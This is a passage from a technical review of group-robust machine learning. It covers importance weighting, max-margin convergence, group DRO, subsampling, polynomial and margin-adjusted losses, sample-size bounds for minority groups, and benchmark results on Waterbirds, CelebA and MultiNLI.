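The max-margin classifier keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved that training with fixed weights leads to this same classifier. Zhai and colleagues extended the result to weights that change during training, as long as they settle at positive values.

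Giving an example a whole-number weight, such as 3, is the same as including it that many times. Copies of a point do not change which boundary is furthest from the nearest point, so these weights do not change it either.

The shape of the loss suggests another explanation. For large margins the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), and

$$w \, e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)},$$

so multiplying the loss by w has the same effect as subtracting log w from the margin. On Waterbirds, the 62-fold weight that group reweighting gives waterbirds on land amounts to a shift of about 4.1. This is a large shift when margins are around 5, but under 1% when they are around 500.

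The argument about wide networks fails here because parameters that grow without limit eventually move too far for the linear approximation to hold. Zhai and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the parameters finite. If the penalty is weak enough that the training loss can still become very low, the network classifies new inputs as a maximum-margin classifier would, except for inputs close to that classifier's boundary.

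### Why larger models can rely more on spurious features

These theorems show that different methods can produce the same model, but not that the model performs badly. If ERM did well on every group, the other methods would too. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied why the shared model often fails on minority groups in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*.

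They first trained models of different sizes with group reweighting. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training data and 25.6% on the test data. Wider networks fitted all the training data, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%, although their average test error fell. Their Waterbirds models were logistic regressions on features from a pretrained network. The best model used 90 features and had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, while those that fitted all the training data had errors of at least 42.4%.

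To explain this, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear classifier on data like Kulkarni and colleagues' toy dataset, with one core and one spurious feature, but with N noise features added:

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right)$$

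In the majority groups the attribute a equals the label y, and in the minority groups it equals −y. The noise features contain no information about the label, but they let a model memorise training examples. When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so a model can correct its prediction on one training example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to its parameters, with almost no effect on its other predictions.

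The amount of memorisation then depends on which feature the model uses. Suppose there are 950 majority and 50 minority examples, the spurious feature has almost no noise, and the core feature has a variance of 1. The core feature has the wrong sign for about 16% of examples, so a model that uses it has to memorise roughly 160 of them. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the 50 minority examples.

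Maximum-margin training favours the second model. The maximum-margin classifier points in the same direction as the smallest parameter vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and each memorised example makes that vector longer. Sagawa and colleagues prove that a model using only the spurious feature can achieve these margins with a squared length of at most a constant plus a term proportional to the number of minority examples. A model using only the core feature needs a squared length at least proportional to the total number of examples. The spurious feature therefore gives the shorter vector when the minority is a small enough share of the data.

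Their main theorem gives a case in which the worst-group error is at least 2/3 with enough noise features. With reweighting, unlimited data and no noise features, it is below 1/4. The proof needs at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, a far higher ratio than in any of the standard datasets. However, they saw the same pattern in a simulation where the majority was only 90% of 3,000 examples. Worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for the largest ones. Larger models were no longer worse when they either balanced the groups or removed the information from the spurious features.

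Subsampling can work where reweighting fails because it changes the data that the model has to fit. With 50 majority and 50 minority examples, a model that uses the core feature has to memorise about 16 examples, while one that uses the spurious feature still has to memorise 50. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subsample of 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network trained on all of the data.

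Extra majority examples can do harm even without a spurious feature. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, studied rare classes, using normally distributed inputs in a very high dimension. For a maximum-margin classifier without a bias term, the probability of mistaking class y for class k is approximately

$$Q\!\left(\frac{s_y\sqrt{N_y}}{\sqrt{1 + N_k/N_y}}\right),$$

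where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, N is the number of training examples in a class and s_y is the strength of the signal in class y. With s_y = 1 and ten examples of each class, the error is about 1.3%. If class k has 1,000 examples instead, the error on class y rises to about 38%. With two classes, the classifier is roughly the sum of one class's training inputs minus the sum of the other's, so the noise in the 1,000 examples swamps the signal from the ten.

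A model may also rely on the spurious feature because it is faster to learn than the core feature. In a toy problem by Idrissi and colleagues, the core feature is almost perfectly reliable, so using it requires no memorisation. But the spurious feature's scale is four times as large and the noise features' scale is 20 times as large, which makes both faster to learn. ERM still used the spurious feature and memorised the minority examples. Reweighting solved the problem only if training stopped at the right time.

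A model's training objective may also reward relying on a spurious feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regression by ERM involves a trade-off between avoiding spurious correlations and lowering the loss on test data that resemble the training data.

### Losses with a longer tail

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that the exponential tail of the logistic loss is to blame, rather than overparameterisation. They propose a loss that falls more slowly once the margin m is above some threshold β:

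$$\ell(m) = \frac{1}{[m - (\beta - 1)]^{\alpha}} \qquad \text{for } m \ge \beta$$

They prove that, on linearly separable data, gradient descent then converges to the direction that minimises $\sum_i w_i / m_i^{\alpha}$, where $m_i$ is the margin of example $i$ when the parameters have length 1, so the weights affect the final classifier. For example, if two inputs are perpendicular and of equal length, the maximum-margin classifier gives both the same margin. With α = 1 and weights of 1 and 8, the polynomial loss gives the second example twice the margin of the first, because the ratio of the margins is the cube root of the ratio of the weights.

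Because of the cube root, the usual weights are too small. If one class is τ times as large as the other, the usual weight on the rare class is τ, but Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the test error for weights between τ³/2 and 2τ³. With an imbalance of ten to one, each rare example gets about 1,000 times the weight of a common one. In their model of two clusters, the test error with these weights can go to zero as the data and dimension grow, while the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe.

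They also tested the loss on ordinary networks trained past the point of fitting all the data. One task was to tell cats from dogs with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training set, and the other used 2% of CelebA. Networks trained with the reweighted polynomial loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than those trained with reweighted cross-entropy, and raising the weights to a power helped further. On the cats and dogs, however, a carefully tuned loss that adjusts margins gave about two points higher accuracy than the polynomial loss.

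Zhai and colleagues accept that changing the loss can preserve the effect of reweighting. Their convergence result for classification also covers Wang and colleagues' loss, but with that loss the limit depends on the weights.

### Adjusting margins instead of weights

Another approach is to make the model aim for larger margins on rare classes or groups. An early version by Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, adjusts the model's outputs by a constant that depends on the size of the class. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, compare constants of this kind with multipliers and weights by putting all three in one loss:

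$$\omega_y \log\!\left(1 + e^{\iota_y} e^{-\Delta_y m}\right)$$

For large margins, this loss is approximately exp(−(Δ_y m − ι_y − log ω_y)). The constant ι_y and the weight ω_y only shift the margin, so their effect fades as margins grow, whereas the multiplier Δ_y rescales the margin. If Δ is 1/2 for the rare class and 1 for the common one, a rare example needs twice the margin to reach the same loss. Kini and colleagues prove that a linear model on separable data converges in direction to a classifier whose margins have this two-to-one ratio, whatever the values of ω and ι.

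Multipliers initially reduce the rare class's influence on training. While the model's outputs are near zero, the gradient from each example is proportional to Δ, which is smaller for the rare class. Constants can offset this, so Kini and colleagues recommend using both.

Their experiments only partly follow the theory. On Waterbirds after 300 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy was 68.1% for ERM, 70.1% with constants and 75.4% with multipliers. Group DRO reached 75.2% by itself and 79.9% with multipliers. But on a version of the image dataset CIFAR-10 in which half the classes had a hundredth as many images as the rest, accuracy averaged over classes was 62.7% for ERM, 78.2% with constants and 73.3% with multipliers. Constants should have no effect in the limit, so these networks were evidently not close to that limit.

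Constants can also be added after training, when the margins have stopped growing and can no longer outgrow them. Mor and Carmon show that this is at least as good as margin adjustment if all classes have equally strong signals. When rare classes have stronger signals, margin adjustment is usually better. In the earlier example, with ten training examples of the rare class and 1,000 of the majority class, the best margin adjustment cuts the error on the rare class from 38% to less than 0.1%. The error with ten examples of each class is 1.3%, so the extra majority examples now help.

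### Shorter training and smaller models

The equivalence theorems apply to linear models or very wide networks trained for a long time without early stopping. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their wide networks may be a poor guide to ordinary ones, whose features change much more during training. They also accept that early stopping lets reweighting beat ERM on some easier tasks. Group DRO's seven-point advantage over ERM on Waterbirds after 300 passes through the training data also suggests that a model can train for a long time without reaching the limit the theorems describe.

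*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyses training before the limit, using a simplified network in which training can set the features of each example freely. The network reaches the same final state with or without weights, but weights change how quickly it learns to distinguish classes. Under ERM, if the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, the network learns to tell the common classes apart about √R times sooner than the rare ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size make the two speeds equal.

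A small network trained on four digits, two with 100 images each and two with ten, showed a similar order. Under ERM, it separated the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With reweighting, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. These results are for training images. The simplified model has no inputs, only features for the training examples, so it explains how fast a network fits rare classes but not how well it will recognise new examples of them.

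Weights can also have a lasting effect if the model is too small to fit everything. This is common when practitioners keep a pretrained network fixed and retrain only its last layer on a modest dataset. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study this case for two classes with normally distributed features and squared loss. Let π be the rare class's share of the data and δ the number of parameters per training example, with δ below 1. The weight on the rare class that makes the two error rates equal is

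$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}.$$

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes, and the second corrects for limited data. If the rare class is 20% of the data, the usual weight is 4. With five examples per parameter (δ = 0.2), the correct weight is 7. When Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network to recognise straight hair in CelebA, they also found that the best weight was larger with fewer examples per parameter.

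In this setting weighting works better than subsampling, whereas Sagawa and colleagues found the opposite for models that fit all their data. Discarding majority examples leaves fewer examples per parameter, which raises the error on both classes. But the formula applies only if δ is less than 2π, which for a 20% minority means more than 2.5 examples per parameter. With fewer, the rare class has the higher error rate however large its weight.

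## Theory: limits set by scarce examples, noisy labels and unequal difficulty

Even if training always found the best solution to its objective and weights never lost their effect, a model could still fail on a small group because the group has too few examples, its labels are noisy, or the objective sets the wrong priorities. More data would remove only some of these limits.

### Too few minority examples

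Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, prove that in some settings no method can do much better than subsampling, even though subsampling discards data (95% of the images on Waterbirds). They study a majority and a minority group, with test data split equally between them. Each input is a single number between 0 and 1. In the first version of the problem, the groups are the two classes, and the only assumption is that each class's density changes gradually with the input.

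The excess risk of a classifier is its error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. Chatterji and colleagues ask how low any algorithm can keep it on the hardest distributions that fit the assumption. The answer, known as the minimax excess risk, is at least

$$\frac{1}{600\; n_{\min}^{1/3}},$$

where n_min is the number of minority examples. The number of majority examples does not appear. To classify an input, one has to know which class is denser there. Unlimited majority data would reveal one of the two densities exactly, but only minority examples carry information about the other.

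A simple subsampling method achieves the same rate. It balances the classes, cuts the interval into about n_min^(1/3) bins and predicts the more common label in each bin. Its excess risk is at most a constant times 1/n_min^(1/3), so halving this upper bound takes eight times as many minority examples. The lower bound is more useful for its rate than for its value, because with 56 minority examples it only rules out an excess risk below about 0.04%.

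In the second version, the groups differ in which inputs are common, but any given input has the same label probabilities in both. Majority examples then help wherever the groups overlap. If the overlap τ runs from 0 (no inputs in common) to 1 (identical groups), the lower bound becomes

$$\frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\min}(2-\tau) + n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\big)^{1/3}}.$$

With 100 minority and 10,000 majority examples, the quantity in the large brackets is 200 with no overlap, 299 with 1% overlap, and 5,150 with 50% overlap. Subsampling is optimal, up to a constant, only when the overlap is small compared with n_min/n_maj. With more overlap, a method that uses the discarded data might do better.

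A method might also outperform subsampling by exploiting more structure than gradually changing densities. Mor and Carmon's margin adjustment, for example, benefits from extra majority examples, but their analysis assumes normally distributed inputs. Real datasets can also be easier than the worst case. In results that Chatterji and colleagues take from Idrissi and colleagues, subsampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.9% on MultiNLI, compared with 78.0% for the best method.

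Chatterji and colleagues also tested the prediction on neural networks trained with reweighted losses, starting from 2,500 images of cats and 500 of dogs. Adding only dog images raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 percentage points, while adding only cat images did little and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original ratio gained less than 2 points over adding dog images alone. Group DRO gave similar results.

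### Guarantees that depend on the smallest group

A recent bound makes the same dependence explicit for group DRO. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, add two penalties to the objective, one on large parameters (with strength λ) and one on unequal group weights (with strength μ). They assume a convex, bounded loss with limited slope, and penalties that stay above some minimum strength. With m groups, the worst-group loss on new data then exceeds that of any fixed reference model by at most an amount of order

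$$\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{n_{\min}}} \;+\; \min_{\lambda,\,\mu}\left\{\lambda + \mu + \frac{1}{\lambda\mu\, n_{\min}}\right\},$$

plus similar terms for the smallest group in the validation set. Here n_min is the size of the smallest training group. The first term is about eight times as large for a smallest group of 56 as for one of 3,498.

The second term reflects a trade-off, because stronger penalties make the model less sensitive to individual training examples but pull it away from the best fit. If λ and μ are equal and constants are ignored, the best strength under this bound is n_min^(−1/3). This is 0.26 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.09 for the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, so the best strength increases as the smallest group shrinks. Because this is only an upper bound, it does not prove that the model must do badly on a small group. It also does not account for what the model learns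 about that group from the others.

*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) derives a related bound for learning which of two actions to take. When estimates improve with data at the same rate in every group, the error depends mainly on the minority groups' sample sizes, and the paper recommends collecting more data from those groups.

A guarantee on overall error is weak for a small group. In multi-group learning, where groups can overlap, researchers often bound how much each group's excess error adds to the total. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) notes that dividing this bound by the group's share of the data gives a bound on the group's own excess error. A bound of 0.01 on the contribution therefore limits excess error to 0.014 in a group with 73% of the data, but only to 0.83 in a group with 1.2%.

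The number of groups matters less than their size. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) proves that the error guarantee must grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups, even with only two classifiers to choose from. Going from 16 groups to 1,000 raises this factor by about 60%.

### Collecting examples on demand

These results assume a fixed dataset. A learner that can choose which group to sample next may need far fewer examples. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, study this as multi-distribution learning. Given k distributions and a fixed class of candidate classifiers, the aim is a worst-case loss within ε of the best that any single candidate can achieve. The richness of the class is measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way.

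Learning each distribution separately takes on the order of dk/ε² examples. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that any method needs at least about (d + k)/ε². *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, and *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) came close at about the same time. With d = 1,000, k = 20 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the total falls from 2 million examples to 102,000. Like group DRO, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm treats the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the hardest mixture, but it also draws new examples during the game.

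The reduction in sample size depends on being able to get those examples, so someone with 56 waterbirds on land and no way to photograph more gains nothing from it. Where collection is possible, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) show in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* that it can be done in about √k rounds, up to logarithmic factors, rather than continuously. The final predictor chooses at random among several classifiers. Zhang and colleagues prove that requiring a single classifier from the class can bring the number of examples needed back to dk/ε².

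Noisy labels reduce the benefit of sharing. With a single distribution and limited label noise, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to 1/ε. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that with k distributions this number grows as k/ε², unless the learner treats each distribution separately. At ε = 0.01, 1/ε² is 100 times as large as 1/ε. They attribute the increase to the difficulty of certifying, from noisy labels, that a classifier is close to the best.

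### Rare examples that a model has to memorise

Even a large group can contain kinds of example that appear only once in the training set. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman argues that a model has to memorise many of these examples. Memorising an example's label helps with similar examples later if its kind makes up about 1/n of the population, where n is the size of the training set, but gains almost nothing if the kind is far rarer. A single example does not reveal which case applies, so a learner can only be sure of the benefit by memorising in both cases.

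Feldman's main theorem puts a price on failing to do so:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{one-off training examples misclassified})$$

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared once in the training set, and both the error and the number of misclassified examples are averages over possible datasets. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 training examples and ten classes, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. An algorithm that does not fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible error of about 15%.

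The argument assumes that the label of a one-off is hard to infer from the rest of the data, and that fitting it changes the model's predictions on similar examples. Under the same conditions, a model may even need to memorise some wrong labels, provided that the label given is still the most likely one. Memorising a mislabelled example is unnecessary and can do harm when it has many correctly labelled neighbours. Li and colleagues note that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets, although Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet experiments support the basic idea.

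Regularisation, model compression and privacy protections all limit memorisation. Feldman calculates the cost when including an example in training can raise the chance of classifying it correctly by at most 50 percentage points:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
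| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If the first two rows were two groups in one dataset, the same restraint would add more than twice as much error for the smaller group as for the larger one. Collecting more data reduces both kinds of error because it leaves fewer subpopulations unseen or seen only once.

This appears to contradict the case for regularising more when groups are small. Whether stronger regularisation helps depends on whether the rare examples follow a rule that the model can learn from other examples. A waterbird on land has the same bill and feet as a waterbird on water, so a model that uses those features does not need to memorise it, and discouraging memorisation may push the model towards them. If an example is the only one from its subpopulation and shares no useful feature with the rest of the data, the model can only memorise it, and strong regularisation makes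 the model more likely to get the whole subpopulation wrong. The same group can contain both kinds of example.

Feldman suggests using different levels of regularisation for different subgroups, which requires knowing what the subgroups are. Memorising may also help with more than near-copies of training examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can handle new combinations of rare features they have memorised.

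### When the worst group cannot improve

Suppose a model predicts label probabilities for two groups and is scored by log loss. The labels in group A are coin flips, so the best prediction is 50% for each label, which gives a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The labels in group B are predictable, and a good model can reach a loss of 0.10. The largest group loss cannot fall below 0.69, so by the min-max objective, a model with losses of 0.69 and 0.10 is no better than one that predicts 50% for every label and has a loss of 0.69 on both groups.

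Once B's loss is below 0.69, A remains the worst group, so Group DRO's training algorithm keeps shifting weight to it. Suppose the losses are 0.69 for A and 0.30 for B, the group weights start out equal, and η_q is 0.5. In the full-batch version, the ratio of A's weight to B's grows by a factor of 1.22 at each step. If the losses stay there, A has about 98% of the weight after 20 steps. Progress on B nearly stops, and the extra weight on A does not lower A's loss.

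With a finite training set the outcome can be worse. A flexible model can lower its training loss on A by memorising the random labels, and then make unfounded, confident predictions on new examples. If it assigns 90% probability to a label chosen at random, its expected loss on new examples from A is 1.20. When the groups compete for the same parameters, the objective also allows B's loss to rise as far as A's level for a tiny improvement on A. *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) gives the example of data collected with bad cameras, where small gains on the bad images can make performance far worse on all the others.

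More examples of the same kind would not lower the 0.69. Better inputs might lower it if the labels only look random because the images leave out relevant detail. More careful labelling would help if the randomness came from the annotators.

### Excess loss and the problem of the baseline

One remedy is to compare each group's loss with the lowest loss thought achievable on it, r_g, and minimise the largest difference:

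$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) - r_g \right\}$$

A group's excess loss is its loss minus its baseline. If the baselines are 0.69 for A and 0.10 for B, a model with losses of 0.70 on A and 0.40 on B has excess losses of 0.01 and 0.30. The weight now moves to B, where training can still reduce the loss.

The baselines are hard to find. Słowik and Bottou describe a simple but compute-intensive approach, which trains a separate model on each group and uses its loss as the baseline. This works worst for the groups that most need help. Suppose B is rare, and a model trained on B alone only reaches a loss of 0.50, although a shared model could reach 0.10. Against that baseline, a loss of 0.40 on B counts as an excess of −0.10, so training focuses on the coin flips again. A baseline that is much too low for A, such as the near-zero training loss of a model that has memorised the labels,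 brings back the original problem.

Even measuring a finished model's loss takes data. If losses vary between examples with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 56 examples has a standard error of 0.07, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,500 examples. The difficulty remains after pooling the groups. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that matching each distribution's own lowest possible error multiplies the number of examples needed by a factor that depends on k. More data would eventually solve this problem, but it would not remove the randomness of the coin flips. A later section covers tests of estimated baselines in multi-task models.

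Choosing a baseline also means judging what performance is acceptable. If a speech recogniser does badly on an accent because the training recordings are poor, a high baseline makes it look as if there is little left to improve for that group. Słowik and Bottou therefore advise first checking whether the separate models' results are good enough. If not, they see no point in using DRO until someone has found the cause, such as insufficient data or an inadequate model.

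### When a DRO solution is also a solution of ordinary training

Słowik and Bottou also show how strongly the solutions of the excess-loss problem depend on the baselines. If a model is at a local minimum of the average loss, and each group's baseline is set to the model's own loss on that group, then the model is also at a local minimum of the excess-loss problem. For example, this holds for an ERM model with group losses of 0.1 and 1.5 if the baselines are 0.1 and 1.5. A nearby model with a lower worst excess would need a lower loss on both groups, so its average loss would also be lower, which is impossible near a local minimum of the average loss.

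They prove a partial converse for a finite number of groups with differentiable losses, convex or not. At any local minimum of the DRO problem, with or without baselines, the average loss over some fixed mixture of the groups has zero gradient. Otherwise a small step would lower every group's loss, including the worst, and the point would not be a local minimum.

But a zero gradient does not guarantee a minimum, so this is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample to fixed weights. Słowik and Bottou give another counterexample, with a single parameter w and losses of tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), plus a tiny quadratic term. The larger loss is lowest at w = 0, where both losses are 0.76. The equally weighted average of the losses also has zero gradient at w = 0, but it is at a peak. At w = 2 the average is about 0.12, although the larger loss is almost 1. Ordinary training on the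 equal mixture would therefore move away from the DRO solution. Słowik and Bottou suspect that large networks often avoid this problem, but say that more evidence is needed. The equivalence is less meaningful in networks that fit all their training data, because every group's training loss is near zero.

With convex losses, suitable fixed weights always exist, but they depend on the baselines, so no single "unbiased" dataset suits every purpose.

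Neither reweighting nor DRO can make up for a model that is too simple. In Słowik and Bottou's illustration with a linear classifier, ERM classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while DRO classified 83% and 82% correctly. More data will not produce a straight boundary that suits both groups if none exists.

### Broad uncertainty sets with unlimited data

Without named groups, DRO over an f-divergence ball selects the same classifier as ERM when the loss is the error rate, as described earlier, unless the worst-case error reaches 100%. For the smoother losses used in training, including logistic loss and cross-entropy, Hu and colleagues prove that DRO has a solution that predicts the same labels as the best classifier for the training distribution. This result assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function.

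To see why, suppose that 70% of the examples at some input have the label +1. If the model predicted −1 there, the positive examples would have the higher loss, so the opponent would give each of them at least as much weight as a negative one. The positive examples would still have most of the weight at that input, so the model could lower its loss by switching to +1. The rarer label is therefore never the better prediction, although the opponent can make the model less confident in the more common one.

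Regression is different because training and testing normally use the same loss. DRO can provide real protection there, though outliers may strongly affect the result.

None of these theorems holds once the opponent can only change the proportions of groups. For one common divergence and a small radius δ, Hu and colleagues show that the worst-case error is

$$\text{average error} + \sqrt{\delta} \times \text{standard deviation of the group errors},$$

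with groups weighted by size. Suppose a classifier has an error of 5% on a group with 90% of the data and 45% on the rest. Its average error is 9% and the standard deviation is 12%, so with δ = 0.5 its worst-case error is about 17.5%. A classifier with an error of 10% on both groups has a higher average error, 10%, but its worst-case error is also 10%. DRO at the level of groups prefers the second classifier, while ERM and DRO at the level of single examples, judged by error rate, prefer the first.

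Hu and colleagues compared the methods using linear models on four datasets, merging the original classes into broader ones and keeping the original classes as groups. On all four, example-level DRO had a higher worst-case error over group proportions than ERM, and group-level DRO had a lower one. On a dataset of printed capital letters, the worst-case error was 52.1% for ERM, 60.1% for example-level DRO and 43.0% for group-level DRO. However, average error on the letters rose from 17.5% with ERM to 34.2% with group-level DRO.

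## Controlled experiments on datasets with labelled groups

The theorems don't establish how ordinary networks behave, so researchers test this directly on datasets with labelled groups. They train the same network on the same data with different methods and measure its accuracy on each group. If accuracy differs between methods by more than chance would produce, the choice of method must have caused the difference.

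Researchers can also change the data in Waterbirds, because the backgrounds are pasted in. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ERM models on versions in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% and 100% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4% respectively. Only the strength of the correlation differed, so it caused the drop. Causes are harder to isolate in CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, for example, photographs of blond men may differ from the rest in unlabelled ways, so an experiment can show that a method improves accuracy on them without showing why.

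### Group DRO with and without strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues carried out the founding experiment. For Waterbirds and CelebA they used ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and for MultiNLI they used BERT, a pretrained language model. They trained each network by ERM and by group DRO under different amounts of regularisation:

- **Long training:** the usual settings, with 300 passes through the data on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. The models ended up fitting nearly every training example.
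- **Strong penalty:** a penalty on large weights that was 10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. Stronger penalties did not help on MultiNLI.
- **Early stopping:** one pass through the images, or three through MultiNLI.

The test accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Dataset | Training | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
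|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Long | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| CelebA | Long | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| MultiNLI | Long | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
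| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

After long training, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was no higher than ERM's on CelebA and less than a point higher on MultiNLI. This is expected, because the models had almost no training loss left to redistribute. With early stopping, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 63 points higher than ERM's on CelebA and 12 points higher on MultiNLI, but its average accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower.

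The difference arises because a strongly regularised model has to misclassify some training examples, and the objective determines which groups those errors fall on. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the ERM model correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

Waterbirds is an exception to the pattern, because group DRO gained 17 points even after long training. Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brings no improvement in this regime, but their own Waterbirds figures contradict this. Both models classified every training image correctly, so the difference must come from the path training took. Kini and colleagues reported a smaller gain of seven points.

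The 63-point gap on CelebA also overstates group DRO's advantage, since ERM does worse after one pass than after 50. In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and stopping time of each method by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Group DRO then scored 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI, while ERM scored 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4%. Group reweighting came close to group DRO on the image datasets, with 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, but scored 64.8% on MultiNLI, lower than ERM.

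Even with the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Adjusting for group size raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points.

In the other experiment, Sagawa and colleagues gave group DRO the wrong groups. They replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. The groups evidently need not be exact, but lipstick is a close proxy for gender, so the result is little evidence of how group DRO would perform when nobody suspects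 the correlation.

### Simple balancing and a better-tuned baseline

Idrissi and colleagues tested whether simpler methods could match group DRO. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, trained each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. These are the resulting worst-group test accuracies, in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
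|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group subsampling averaged 78.8%, only 1.7 points less than group DRO, despite discarding most of the data. A pass through the data took 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 with group DRO. Group DRO's lead came entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%.

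Small differences in this table mean little. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, according to *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025). If they are the worst group for both methods, group DRO's 1.3-point lead over subsampling on CelebA amounts to about two photographs.

The nine-point gap on MultiNLI is too large to dismiss in this way. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too strong a correction for this dataset. Few sentence pairs contain a negation word, so the model has to learn other features anyway, and removing a mild correlation does not make up for the lost data. Reweighting with early stopping has a similar effect, because the model trains on only part of the large groups before training ends. Group DRO can shift weight by smaller amounts. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding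 that group reweighting failed on the same dataset.

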